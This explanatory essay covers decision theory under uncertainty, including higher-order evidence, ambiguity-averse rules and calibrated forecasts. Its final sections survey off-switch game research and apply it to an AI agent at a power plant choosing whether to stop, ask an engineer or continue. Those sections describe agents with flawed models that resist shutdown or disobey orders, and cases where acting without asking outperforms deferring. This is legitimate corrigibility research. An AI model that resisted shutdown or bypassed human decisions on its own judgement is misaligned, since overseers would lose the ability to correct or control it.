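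Those who think the pilot should stay confident about the fuel disagree about what she should think of her own reasoning. "Steadfasters" hold that she should dismiss the warning. "Level-splitters", such as Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, hold that she should base her beliefs about the fuel on her first-order evidence and her beliefs about her reasoning on her higher-order evidence. On this view, she may be confident that she has enough fuel while thinking that this confidence is probably irrational.

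Christensen accepts that lowering confidence has a drawback. Even a perfect reasoner who received misleading evidence that she had been drugged would have to give up a conclusion she had correctly drawn from evidence she fully understood. He still thinks lowering confidence is the best response, because the alternative is to ignore a serious warning about oneself.

### An attempt to respect both kinds of evidence

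Sliwa and Horowitz test these views with the case of Anton, an anaesthetist choosing between two doses for a patient. He correctly works out that dose B is right. The hospital's chef then confesses to having put mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten such mushrooms choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken, because the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but Anton has no way of knowing this.

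If Anton dismisses the chef's warning, he is being dogmatic. Level-splitting has a less obvious problem. Suppose he correctly calculates doses for ten patients and stays highly confident in each. He expected to get about six right, but his confidence in each dose suggests that he got nearly all of them right. He could then conclude that the mushrooms don't affect him, even though nobody has checked any of the doses. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a strong objection to level-splitting, because evidence of impairment would be worthless if people could overturn it by consulting the judgements it calls into question.

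White's rule avoids bootstrapping but wrongly makes the medical records irrelevant to whether someone's confidence is rational. Anton's colleague Anna looks at the same records, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same warning. Under White's rule, she is fully rational if she is 60% confident in A, just as Anton is if he is 60% confident in B.

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a rule they call Evidential Calibration: when the evidence favours a claim, people's confidence in that claim should equal the expected reliability of their educated guess that it is true. The records favour B, so both Anton and Anna should be 60% confident in B. Their reliability determines only how strongly they should favour the dose that the evidence supports. Anna is therefore mistaken to favour A, even though her confidence is suitably modest.

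This captures the difference between good and bad reasoning, but it doesn't help Anton or Anna find out who has reasoned well. Each thinks the records favour the dose they chose, so each will try to follow the rule by being 60% confident in their own answer, just as they would under White's rule. They need a check by someone who hasn't eaten the mushrooms. Similarly, in Christensen's example, a medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours is less confident in a diagnosis until there has been time to recheck it carefully. In an emergency, there may not be time for a check.

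### Doubting the doubt

The pilot has to judge whether she is impaired with the same brain that may be short of oxygen. Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia doesn't affect how the pilot responds to the news about it, and Schoenfield also sets this complication aside.

Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument is that an exception for evidence of impairment can be doubted just as the original rule can. Suppose a pilot follows the rule "believe the results of careful calculations", except when she has evidence that she is impaired. She might then learn that she is applying the exception badly, perhaps because of a drug that affects how people respond to warnings. She would need another rule for when to trust the exception, and she could have reason to doubt that rule too. Either the rules go on forever or they stop at one that no evidence can overturn. But if evidence can't overturn that last rule,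 it is hard to see why the same couldn't be true of the rule for her original calculation.

Calibrationism can undermine itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, which is some evidence that its supporters have reasoned badly, so by their own rule they should be less confident in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Elga argues that the most basic principles for responding to doubt must be exempt from it. Christensen thinks people should keep following the right principle even when they have reason to doubt it. This avoids an endless series of doubts about which principle to follow, but people who take his advice will sometimes hold beliefs they suspect are irrational.

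No rule can protect a thinker against every impairment, but some impairments do less damage than others, and Elga recommends caution mainly about "tricky matters". A mildly hypoxic pilot may still be able to compare an altimeter reading with 10,000 feet, which is much easier than calculating fuel. She may not need an accurate estimate of her own condition either. With the losses above, she should fly on only if she is more than 98% confident of having enough fuel, which requires the chance of hypoxia to be below about 2.6%. She should therefore land at the nearer airstrip whether she puts that chance at 10% or 50%.

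An impaired pilot may put the chance that she is impaired at 1% and fly on. She is safer using figures that healthy people have collected from many flights, or following a response she decided on before take-off.

### What to believe and what to do

Both camps can agree that the pilot should land at the nearer airstrip. Christensen and Smithies treat this as a reason to think she should also change her belief. Smithies argues that people can rationally believe something only if they can rationally act on it. The pilot can't rationally act on the belief that she has enough fuel, so she can't rationally hold it. He still insists that her evidence supports the belief as strongly as ever. He thinks she can't rationally hold it because ordinary thinkers can't reliably base their beliefs on such evidence when they might be impaired.

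Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes criticizing a belief from criticizing the person who holds it. The pilot's belief can be rational because her evidence supports it, even though she is unreasonable to keep it. Ignoring a warning that her reasoning may be impaired shows a bad habit of thinking, even when it does no harm.

The same distinction can explain why she shouldn't fly on. If 100 pilots in her position all fly on, about 20 will run out of fuel, using the figures above. Their total expected loss is 1,025, compared with 100 if they all land at the nearer airstrip, so flying on is a bad habit even for a pilot whose own calculation was sound. But this comparison requires the error rate of pilots at that altitude, which calibrationists say should set her confidence. A pilot who accepts Lasonen-Aarnio's view must use that rate when she decides what to do, even if she doesn't use it when she decides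 what to believe. If she used the 99% that her evidence supports, flying on would have the smaller expected loss.

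## Choosing an action for a range of probabilities

The pilot could work out what to do because she had figures for how often pilots make mistakes at high altitude. An agent in a new kind of emergency may have no such figures, and its evidence may show only that the chance of a failure is between 2% and 50%. A Bayesian would average over that range and act on the average. Supporters of robust rules would instead have the agent choose an action that does tolerably well across the whole range.

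### Ellsberg's urns

The classic argument for keeping the range comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes it with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the player doesn't know the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball from either urn pays $100. People often don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on urn A.

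No single probability can explain this. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B seems to think that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. The same person would also rather bet on red from urn A, so they seem to think the same about red, but the two chances in urn B must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the player has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so she considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings across them. If she thinks the share of black balls could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, a bet on either colour from urn B could be worth as little as $25, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

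In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) describes a doctor who thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all support that figure, while the second patient's tests contradict each other. Minimising expected loss means recommending the same treatment to both, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient.

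The usual argument for using a single probability is that if someone's prices for bets break the laws of probability, another person can combine the bets so that she loses whatever happens. Hill replies that this assumes she has one price at which she would either buy or sell. Suppose an urn of 100 black and white balls has at least 10 black and 20 white ones. A cautious person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. Between those prices she does neither, and nobody can force her into a sure loss. An agent in an emergency can't decline to bet in this way, because it takes a risk whether it stops, asks or continues. It therefore needs a rule for choosing an action when it has a range of probabilities.

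### Assuming the worst probability

Let L(a, p) be the expected loss from action a when the probability of failure is p, and let C be the set of probabilities the agent takes seriously. The worst-case rule is to choose the action a that minimizes the maximum of L(a, p) over all p in C. Gilboa and Schmeidler state the rule in terms of gains, as choosing the action with the highest minimum expected utility, so economists call it maxmin expected utility. The worst case for an action is the probability in C that gives it the highest expected loss. That expected loss is usually smaller than the loss from the worst possible outcome.

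Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences fit this rule if and only if they meet five conditions, three of which are common in theories of choice. The fourth is that mixing the same sure outcome into two options never changes which option is better. The fifth is aversion to uncertainty, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour from urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she may prefer that to betting on either colour directly.

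Suppose the evidence in the cooling example supports only a range of 2% to 50%, with d = 0.1.

| Action | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Ask | 0.16 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Continue | 0.4 | 10 | 9 |

The largest expected losses are 1 for stopping, 1.55 for asking and 10 for continuing, so under the worst-case rule the agent stops. No action gets better as p rises, so the agent acts as if the chance of failure were 50%, the top of the range, and the bottom makes no difference. With the urns, the worst case depends on the bet, because a bet on black does worst when few balls are black and a bet on red does worst when many are.

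### Minimising regret

The last column of the table is for a rule that Savage proposed, minimax regret. The regret of an action is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best action at the same probability:

R(a, p) = L(a, p) − min L(b, p), with the minimum over all available actions b

Under minimax regret, the agent finds each action's largest regret over the range and chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. At 2%, asking is best, so stopping has a regret of 1 − 0.158, or about 0.84. At 50%, stopping is best, so asking has a regret of 0.55 and continuing has a regret of 9. The agent should therefore ask. This differs from the worst-case rule's choice because regret includes what a needless shutdown wastes.

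In this example, choosing between asking and stopping by minimax regret is the same as acting on the midpoint of the range, 26%. This is below the 31% threshold for stopping, so the AI asks. A Bayesian who found every probability in the range equally plausible would also ask, because those probabilities average 26%.

Minimax regret can make the choice depend on an option that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the plant also has a backup cooling system. Using it causes no loss if the main cooling has failed, but damages a working plant, for a loss of 1.2. At 50%, using the backup has an expected loss of 0.6, which raises the regret of asking to 0.95. At 2%, using the backup has a regret of about 1.02. The largest regret of stopping is still 0.84, which is now lower than that of any other option, so the agent switches from asking to stopping.

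### Weighing the probabilities in the range

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that can fall anywhere between averaging and assuming the worst. It gives an action f the value:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here u measures how good each outcome is, and E_π averages u over the outcomes for one possible set of probabilities, π. The function φ transforms that average, and E_μ averages the transformed values over all the possible sets, weighted by how plausible each set is. If φ is a straight line, the agent chooses as a Bayesian would. If φ is concave, so that it falls faster as results get worse, the agent is averse to not knowing which set of probabilities is right.

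Suppose the chance of failure is either 2% or 50%, and the two are equally plausible. The expected loss from asking is then 0.158 or 1.55, with an average of 0.854. One possible choice for φ is −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion. With α = 0.5, asking is as bad as a certain loss of 0.97, so the agent still asks. With α = 1, asking is as bad as a certain loss of 1.08, so the agent stops. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the worst-case rule is the limit as aversion goes to infinity.

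This model needs a weight for every probability in the range. Hill asks why an agent that can supply such weights doesn't simply use them to average the probabilities, since a 20% chance of a 50% chance of winning is a 10% chance of winning. He reports Marinacci's reply that people may reasonably treat randomness in the world differently from ignorance of how the world works. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a case that fits this distinction, in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. But an agent in an emergency has to choose before it can collect those data, and a Bayesian would still say that only the average matters for a single choice.

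### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Under the worst-case rule, an agent uses the same range of probabilities whether $1 or $1 billion is at stake. Hill proposes instead that an agent should need more confidence in a belief to rely on it when the stakes are higher. He represents beliefs as nested ranges, with the agent more confident in the wider ones. A separate function, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a range to each decision according to its stakes. The agent can then apply the worst-case rule or another rule to that range.

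Climate scientists already report some findings in a similar form. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives the example of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and warming of at least 1.5°C is virtually certain.

In the cooling example, suppose the agent's best guess is 20%, and it is fairly confident in a range of 10% to 30% and very confident in a range of 2% to 50%. On a small test rig, where the losses are in thousands of dollars, it might use the 10% to 30% range. The largest expected loss from asking is then 0.97, so it asks. At a full-size plant, where the same losses are in billions, it might use the 2% to 50% range, in which case it stops. A Bayesian who minimises expected loss would choose the same action in both places, because multiplying every loss by a million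 doesn't change the thresholds.

Hill also describes a version in which one action is better than another only if it has the smaller expected loss at every probability in the range. Asking has a smaller expected loss than continuing at every probability from 2% to 50%, so this version rules out continuing. But asking has a smaller expected loss than stopping only below 31%, so the agent cannot rank those two and needs some other way to choose.

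### When stopping is dangerous too

In the calculations so far, stopping loses exactly 1, so the worst-case rule selects it. Suppose instead that a hospital depends on the plant for power and nobody knows whether the hospital's generators will start. The loss from stopping, c, might then be anything from 1 to 12. The plant also loses c if the engineer orders a stop, so the expected loss from asking is p(2 + 0.9c) + 0.1.

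The worst case is now p = 50% and c = 12. The expected loss is 12 for stopping, 10 for continuing and 6.5 for asking, so the agent asks. It asks whenever c could be more than 2. The agent also asks under minimax regret, because the largest regret from stopping rises to about 11.6.

The worst-case rule therefore doesn't always favor shutting down when an agent is in doubt. Which action is cautious depends on the risks of every option, including the one engineers call safe. As with the correction for flawed reasoning, designers bias the agent's choice if they allow for doubt about only one option.

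### When a forecaster is partly calibrated

A forecaster's record can provide some of the limits on what the true probabilities might be. Kiyani and colleagues consider forecasters that pass some calibration tests but not all of them. If f(X) is the forecast and Y is the outcome, a test is a function h, and the forecaster passes it if:

E[h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] = 0

If h is always 1, passing the test means the average forecast matches the overall frequency of failures. If h is 1 for forecasts below 10% and 0 for all others, passing means the average of those forecasts below 10% matches the frequency of failures in those cases. A fully calibrated forecaster passes every such test.

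The method has four steps:

1. List the tests that the forecaster passes.
2. Find every function q that is compatible with those tests, where q(v) is the true frequency of failures when the forecast is v.
3. For each policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every forecast, find the q that makes its average loss largest.
4. Choose the policy whose largest average loss is smallest.

If the forecaster has passed no tests, the agent has to ignore the forecasts and guard against any outcome. If the forecaster has passed every test, only one q remains, and the agent should treat the forecasts as correct. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy between these extremes is to replace each forecast with a particular worst-case probability and choose the best action for that probability.

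Suppose the plant's forecaster gives half of all warnings a 0.4% chance of being real and the other half a 39.6% chance, and the agent knows only that the average, 20%, is right. If the agent trusts the forecasts, it continues at 0.4% and stops at 39.6%. Its average loss is then 0.54 if the forecasts are right, but 4.5 if 40% of the first group and none of the second are real, which would also average 20%. If the agent instead treats every warning as 20% likely to be real, it always asks, and its average loss is 0.68 in either case. That is 0.14 more than the loss from trusting the forecasts when they are right, and 3.82 less when they are wrong in this way.

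The paper's main result is that the agent can trust the forecasts again once they are calibrated on its own decisions, which requires far less than full calibration. In the plant, this means sorting the forecasts into three groups, by whether they would make the agent continue, ask or stop, and checking that the average forecast in each group matches the frequency of failures. The agent takes the same action throughout a group, so its average loss depends only on the group's average probability, which the check has confirmed. The best policy stays the same if the forecaster passes further tests.

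This is much easier to check than full calibration, but the groups depend on the losses and on the delay. If the engineer is slow to answer and d rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold for stopping falls from 31% to 8.6%. Many forecasts then move from the "ask" group to the "stop" group, and the old checks no longer guarantee anything about the new groups. Small calibration errors matter less, because Kiyani and colleagues show that the possible loss from trusting the forecasts is at most proportional to the error times the number of actions times how steeply the losses change with the probability.

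The researchers tested the method on data about daily bicycle hire and California house prices. A small neural network made the forecasts, which were used to decide how many bicycles to provide or how much to invest. Training had made the forecast errors roughly uncorrelated with the forecasts, and the robust policy relied only on that property. On ordinary test data, the robust policy did slightly worse than trusting the forecasts, with an average utility of 0.463 against 0.474 for bicycles and 0.207 against 0.216 for houses. When the researchers changed the outcomes to do the most harm to a policy of trusting the forecasts, the robust policy did better, with 0.412 against 0.393 for bicycles and 0.166 against 0.155 for houses.

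So robustness had a small drawback and a somewhat larger benefit. But the researchers designed these changes to preserve the one property the robust policy relied on, and a real emergency may not preserve it. A cooling monitor on a 42-degree day could fail tests it passed in milder weather, and a policy based on those tests would then have no guarantee.

### Limiting the size of the error

Rothblum and Yona, in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), assume a limit on how wrong the forecasts can be. Their decision-maker chooses between two actions, faces two possible outcomes, and wants to minimise the largest possible regret.

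The same approach works for the plant if we leave out the engineer. Suppose that at every stated probability, the true frequency could be up to α higher or lower. If α is 5 percentage points or less, the agent should still stop above 5%, because an estimate of 5% could be too high or too low by the same amount. If α is 6 points, the threshold falls to 4%. At a stated 4%, the true figure could be anywhere from zero, where stopping has a regret of 1, to 10%, where continuing has a regret of 1. If α is 10 points, the agent should stop at any estimate above zero. The threshold falls because a true probability can't be negative, so a low estimate can be too low by more than it can be too high.

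Kiyani and colleagues use group averages. A limit on the error at every forecast is a stronger assumption, but they consider it reasonable for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a failure is real.

### Who chooses the range

Bayesians object that a range is as much a judgement as a single number. Under the worst-case rule, an agent asks if its range is 2% to 30% but stops if its range is 2% to 32%. Evidence too weak to support a single probability seems unlikely to settle which of those ranges is right.

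Including every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out would make the range far too wide. Hill points out that even after a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the only shares of black balls that the draws strictly rule out are 0% and 100%. Someone has to narrow the range, and they may mix what they believe with how cautious they want to be. A wide range from an engineer could mean that the evidence is poor or that the engineer dislikes risk.

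Hill's rule is meant to separate the experts' judgements from those of whoever is responsible for the decision. The experts supply the ranges and their confidence in each, and the decision-maker chooses how much confidence the decision requires. This makes it clearer who is responsible for which judgement, but it requires more judgements. The exact range matters less under some rules than others. Under minimax regret, for example, if the bottom of the range is 2%, the agent asks as long as the top is below about 60%.

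### Changing plans and refusing information

A more technical objection is that robust rules lead to strange behaviour when information arrives in stages. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who considers the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiments rational must also accept as rational behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10. Under the worst-case rule, a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67, because its chance of winning is exactly two thirds. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The player therefore plans to bet on "red or yellow". Then she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, and may choose again. The chance of red could now be zero, while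 the chance of black is at least one third, so she switches to "black or yellow". If she had foreseen this, she would have preferred not to learn anything about the ball, even for free.

The same thing can happen in the plant. Suppose the agent knows that exactly 20% of warnings are real, so it plans to ask, with an expected loss of 0.68. A new indicator light comes on for half of all warnings, but nobody knows how the light is related to failures. Whether the agent sees the light on or off, the chance of failure could then be anything from 0% to 40%. At 40%, asking has an expected loss of 1.26, so under the worst-case rule the agent stops, with a loss of 1, and would have done better not to look at the light. A Bayesian with no reason to connect the light with failures in either direction would stay at 20% and ask.

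Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing the information is a reasonable trade-off. Looking gives the agent information but postpones the decision until its preferences will have changed. If the agent could commit to a plan, it would never be worse off for looking, because it could plan to ignore what it saw. Programmers can make an agent keep to a plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that its choices can then depend on irrelevant past events. In one of their examples, a player who has already paid 3 to improve a bet chooses red, while one who hasn't paid chooses black, although both have the same information and the payment no longer affects which colour is better.

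Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the player has reversed a plan. If she thought she might learn the exact colour, or nothing, she never made a plan for learning only that the ball isn't yellow. If she did expect to learn only that, Hill shows that her range of probabilities must take a form that removes the conflict. This is less helpful for a plant, where designers know in advance which readings the agent may receive and would have to give it ranges of that form even if the evidence suggested others. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* adds that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments don't apply to newer models, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret aside.

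The objection is weak when an agent chooses only once and can learn nothing more. It also doesn't apply to the engineer's answer, which by assumption settles whether the failure is real and so can't widen the range. The problem comes from partial clues whose meaning is uncertain, such as the indicator light. A failing plant may produce many such clues.

### Caution that ignores evidence

The worst-case rule also ignores some evidence. In the cooling example, it makes the agent treat a range of 2% to 50% the same as a range of 49% to 50%, although the second is much stronger evidence of danger. If the range is 2% to 50% and the true figure is 2%, stopping loses more than six times as much as asking.

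The other rules use more of the evidence. Minimax regret also depends on the bottom of the range, the smooth model gives weight to the probabilities in between, and Hill's rule uses the widest ranges only when the stakes are highest. Kiyani and colleagues' rule allows the agent to become less cautious as its forecaster passes more of the relevant tests. But each rule needs more information than the worst-case rule, and an agent in a new kind of emergency may not have it.

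Assuming the worst makes more sense when an opponent can influence the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people distrust urn B because, in ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have arranged them. They think this distrust is sensible when someone might be cheating but a mistake when nobody can tamper with the urn. The agent that defends an industrial network faces an intruder who may choose the attack the agent handles worst, so the top of the range may well be the right figure to use. No opponent decides when a cooling pump fails, so an agent that assumes the worst about the pump will stop the plant too often.

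## Leaving the decision to a human

In the cooling example, the engineer has always been right so far, which makes asking her seem like a good choice. More generally, deferring can help because an overseer often knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this argument mathematically, examining when a robot whose only goal is to serve a human has a reason to let her switch it off.

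### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

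The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, then:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, at even odds. Acting is worth 0 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is 5 more than either alternative, so the incentive to wait is 5.

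The paper's first theorem shows that, whatever the robot believes, waiting is never worse than the other two moves if the human is rational. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is because, with a rational human, Δ is the smaller of two amounts, neither of which can be negative. The first is the expected gain from good actions that the human allows, which the robot would miss by switching itself off. The second is the expected loss from bad actions that she stops, which the robot would incur by acting at once.

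The human's answer, like the sensor's maintenance record in the earlier example, is free information, which can't make a Bayesian's choice worse on average. But the answer can only help if it depends on U. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would be a random mixture of acting and switching off, and it couldn't do better on average than the better of the two.

The robot in the original game is unsure what the human wants, whereas everyone in the plant agrees on the losses and the agent is unsure whether the cooling has failed. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game fits any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a human. The argument works only if the human is better than the agent at telling whether the action is good.

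### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, because it knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is unlikely to notice a real fault.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Let q, which is at least 50%, be the robot's probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −10. Acting is then worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10(q − e), so the incentive to wait is 10(1 − q − e).

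| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time | Human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 |

The robot should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong, 1 − q. This rule is sensible if q is calibrated. But suppose the robot estimates that 99% of its actions are good when only 80% are, and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting would gain 1 on average, but the robot calculates a loss of 0.9 and acts alone. The more an agent overestimates its own success, the more it undervalues asking and the less willing it is to ask.

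Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. With β = 5, she gets a choice worth +10 or −10 wrong about 12% of the time, and a choice worth +1 or −1 wrong about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is:

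Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her answers track the value. The second is the loss her overruling would cause if it were unrelated to the value, as with lightning.

Emergencies make human errors more likely. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, note that people who are short of time may choose at random. If an engineer has time to think in half of all cases and guesses in the other half, she errs at least 25% of the time. If a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −10, an agent should then act alone whenever it is more than 75% sure that the action is good.

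The direction of the errors matters too. Wängberg and colleagues derive the value of waiting for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes:

value of waiting = P(good) × r × (average gain if good) − P(bad) × m × (average loss if bad)

Here r is the chance that the human allows a good action and m is the chance that she allows a bad one. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. If she is strict and allows 70% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. If she is lenient and allows 95% of good actions and 30% of bad ones, waiting is worth 4.75 − 15 = −10.25, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

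In the plant, the loss is very large if the engineer wrongly says to carry on during a real failure. If p is 20%, d is 0.1 and she errs in either direction with probability e, the expected loss from asking her is 0.68 + 4.22e. The loss from stopping is 1, so the agent should ask only if her error rate is below about 7.6%.

A person can also look unreliable without making mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare, such as a risk to workers and a power cut at a hospital. She may choose differently on different days, and an agent that mistakes this for irrationality will have less reason to ask her. They argue that agents should allow for people who find neither option better but don't consider the two equal.

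### What asking costs

The off-switch game also assumes that asking for feedback causes no loss. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the game's main results fail without this assumption. Without it, an agent should ask only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the expected loss from asking, including the loss from the delay.

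The thresholds in the cooling example follow this rule. At p = 20%, an instant and free answer would reduce the expected loss by 0.8. The engineer's time subtracts 0.1 from that benefit and the delay subtracts 3.8d, so asking stops being worthwhile once d exceeds about 18%. Delay matters in the plant because a real failure continues to develop during the wait, whereas nothing gets worse while the robot waits in the off-switch game. A later section covers how long overseers take in practice.

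Asking can be wasteful even when there is plenty of time. In the earlier case of 1,000 warnings a year, continuing through all of them had an expected loss of 40. Asking about every one would lose about 106, mostly because of the engineer's time.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The first theorem requires a correct prior. If the agent's beliefs leave out the truth, it can be sure of something false, and no answer from the human will change its mind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an agent whose programmers may have made a sign error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a human values by observing her.)

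The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path. The risky path is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case it is. In 10% of agents, the sign error makes the −50 look like +54 to the agent. A faulty agent thinks the risky path is worth at least 2 whatever the human says, so it always takes it. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the path is harmful. These cases lose 50 each and contribute −2.5 to the average, which is more than the other cases can make up.

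Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the harm happens. This makes no difference if the agent decides for itself whether to comply, because a faulty agent won't give up something it is sure is good. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe path and then shut down any agent that takes the risky one. The human gets 1 from the 90% of agents that work and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.9.

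A shutdown command is most needed when other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should work even if parts of the agent's model of the world or of human values are wrong. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a human wants from the orders it receives. If the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot does better than one that always obeys by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best.

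The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose the plant's agent considers repairs and lost output but not the hospital that depends on the power. If the engineer orders it to keep the plant running for the hospital's sake, the order will look like a mistake to the agent.

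Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards obedience until models improve, because a robot's model of human preferences is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. They suggest three ways to do this:

1. Give the robot a model with too many features instead of too few.
2. Have it adopt whichever preferences make the human's orders most likely, without weighing them against a prior. This robot follows a first order whenever some preferences in its model would justify it. It also acts the same way even if it has misjudged how error-prone the human is, as long as her errors follow the assumed pattern.
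3. Have it obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, while checking how often it would have followed each order if that had been the first. If the answer isn't close to always, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying.

The trial period improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. But Carey found a case where it fails. If the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, so it will pass the check and then carry out the bad action every time.

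The advice to err towards obedience is also incomplete for an emergency. It applies to an agent that has received an order, but the plant's agent, however obedient, has to decide whether to wait for one or act before it arrives.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a piece of code that will delete the files, equally likely to be legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

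| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1.0, the human expects an average of −1 and refuses. With version 2.0, she expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern. The human again agrees only if she has version 2.0. The four equally likely payoffs are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4. Acting alone does some harm when the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, but it also gains the +3 that a cautious human would have refused. Always deferring is therefore a mistake here, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

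If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she would run it in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows everything the agent knows, or the agent can tell her all of it, the agent always defers to her in at least one best plan. They also prove that if the agent knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait for her.

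Cases in between are harder to predict. Giving the human more information, or letting the agent send a few more messages, can make the agent defer less often under the best plan. In a variant of the example with three versions of the system, the assistant always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, it waits with only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. An agent with hundreds of sensors and a minute to spare is probably one of these in-between cases, because it can tell the engineer only some of what it knows.

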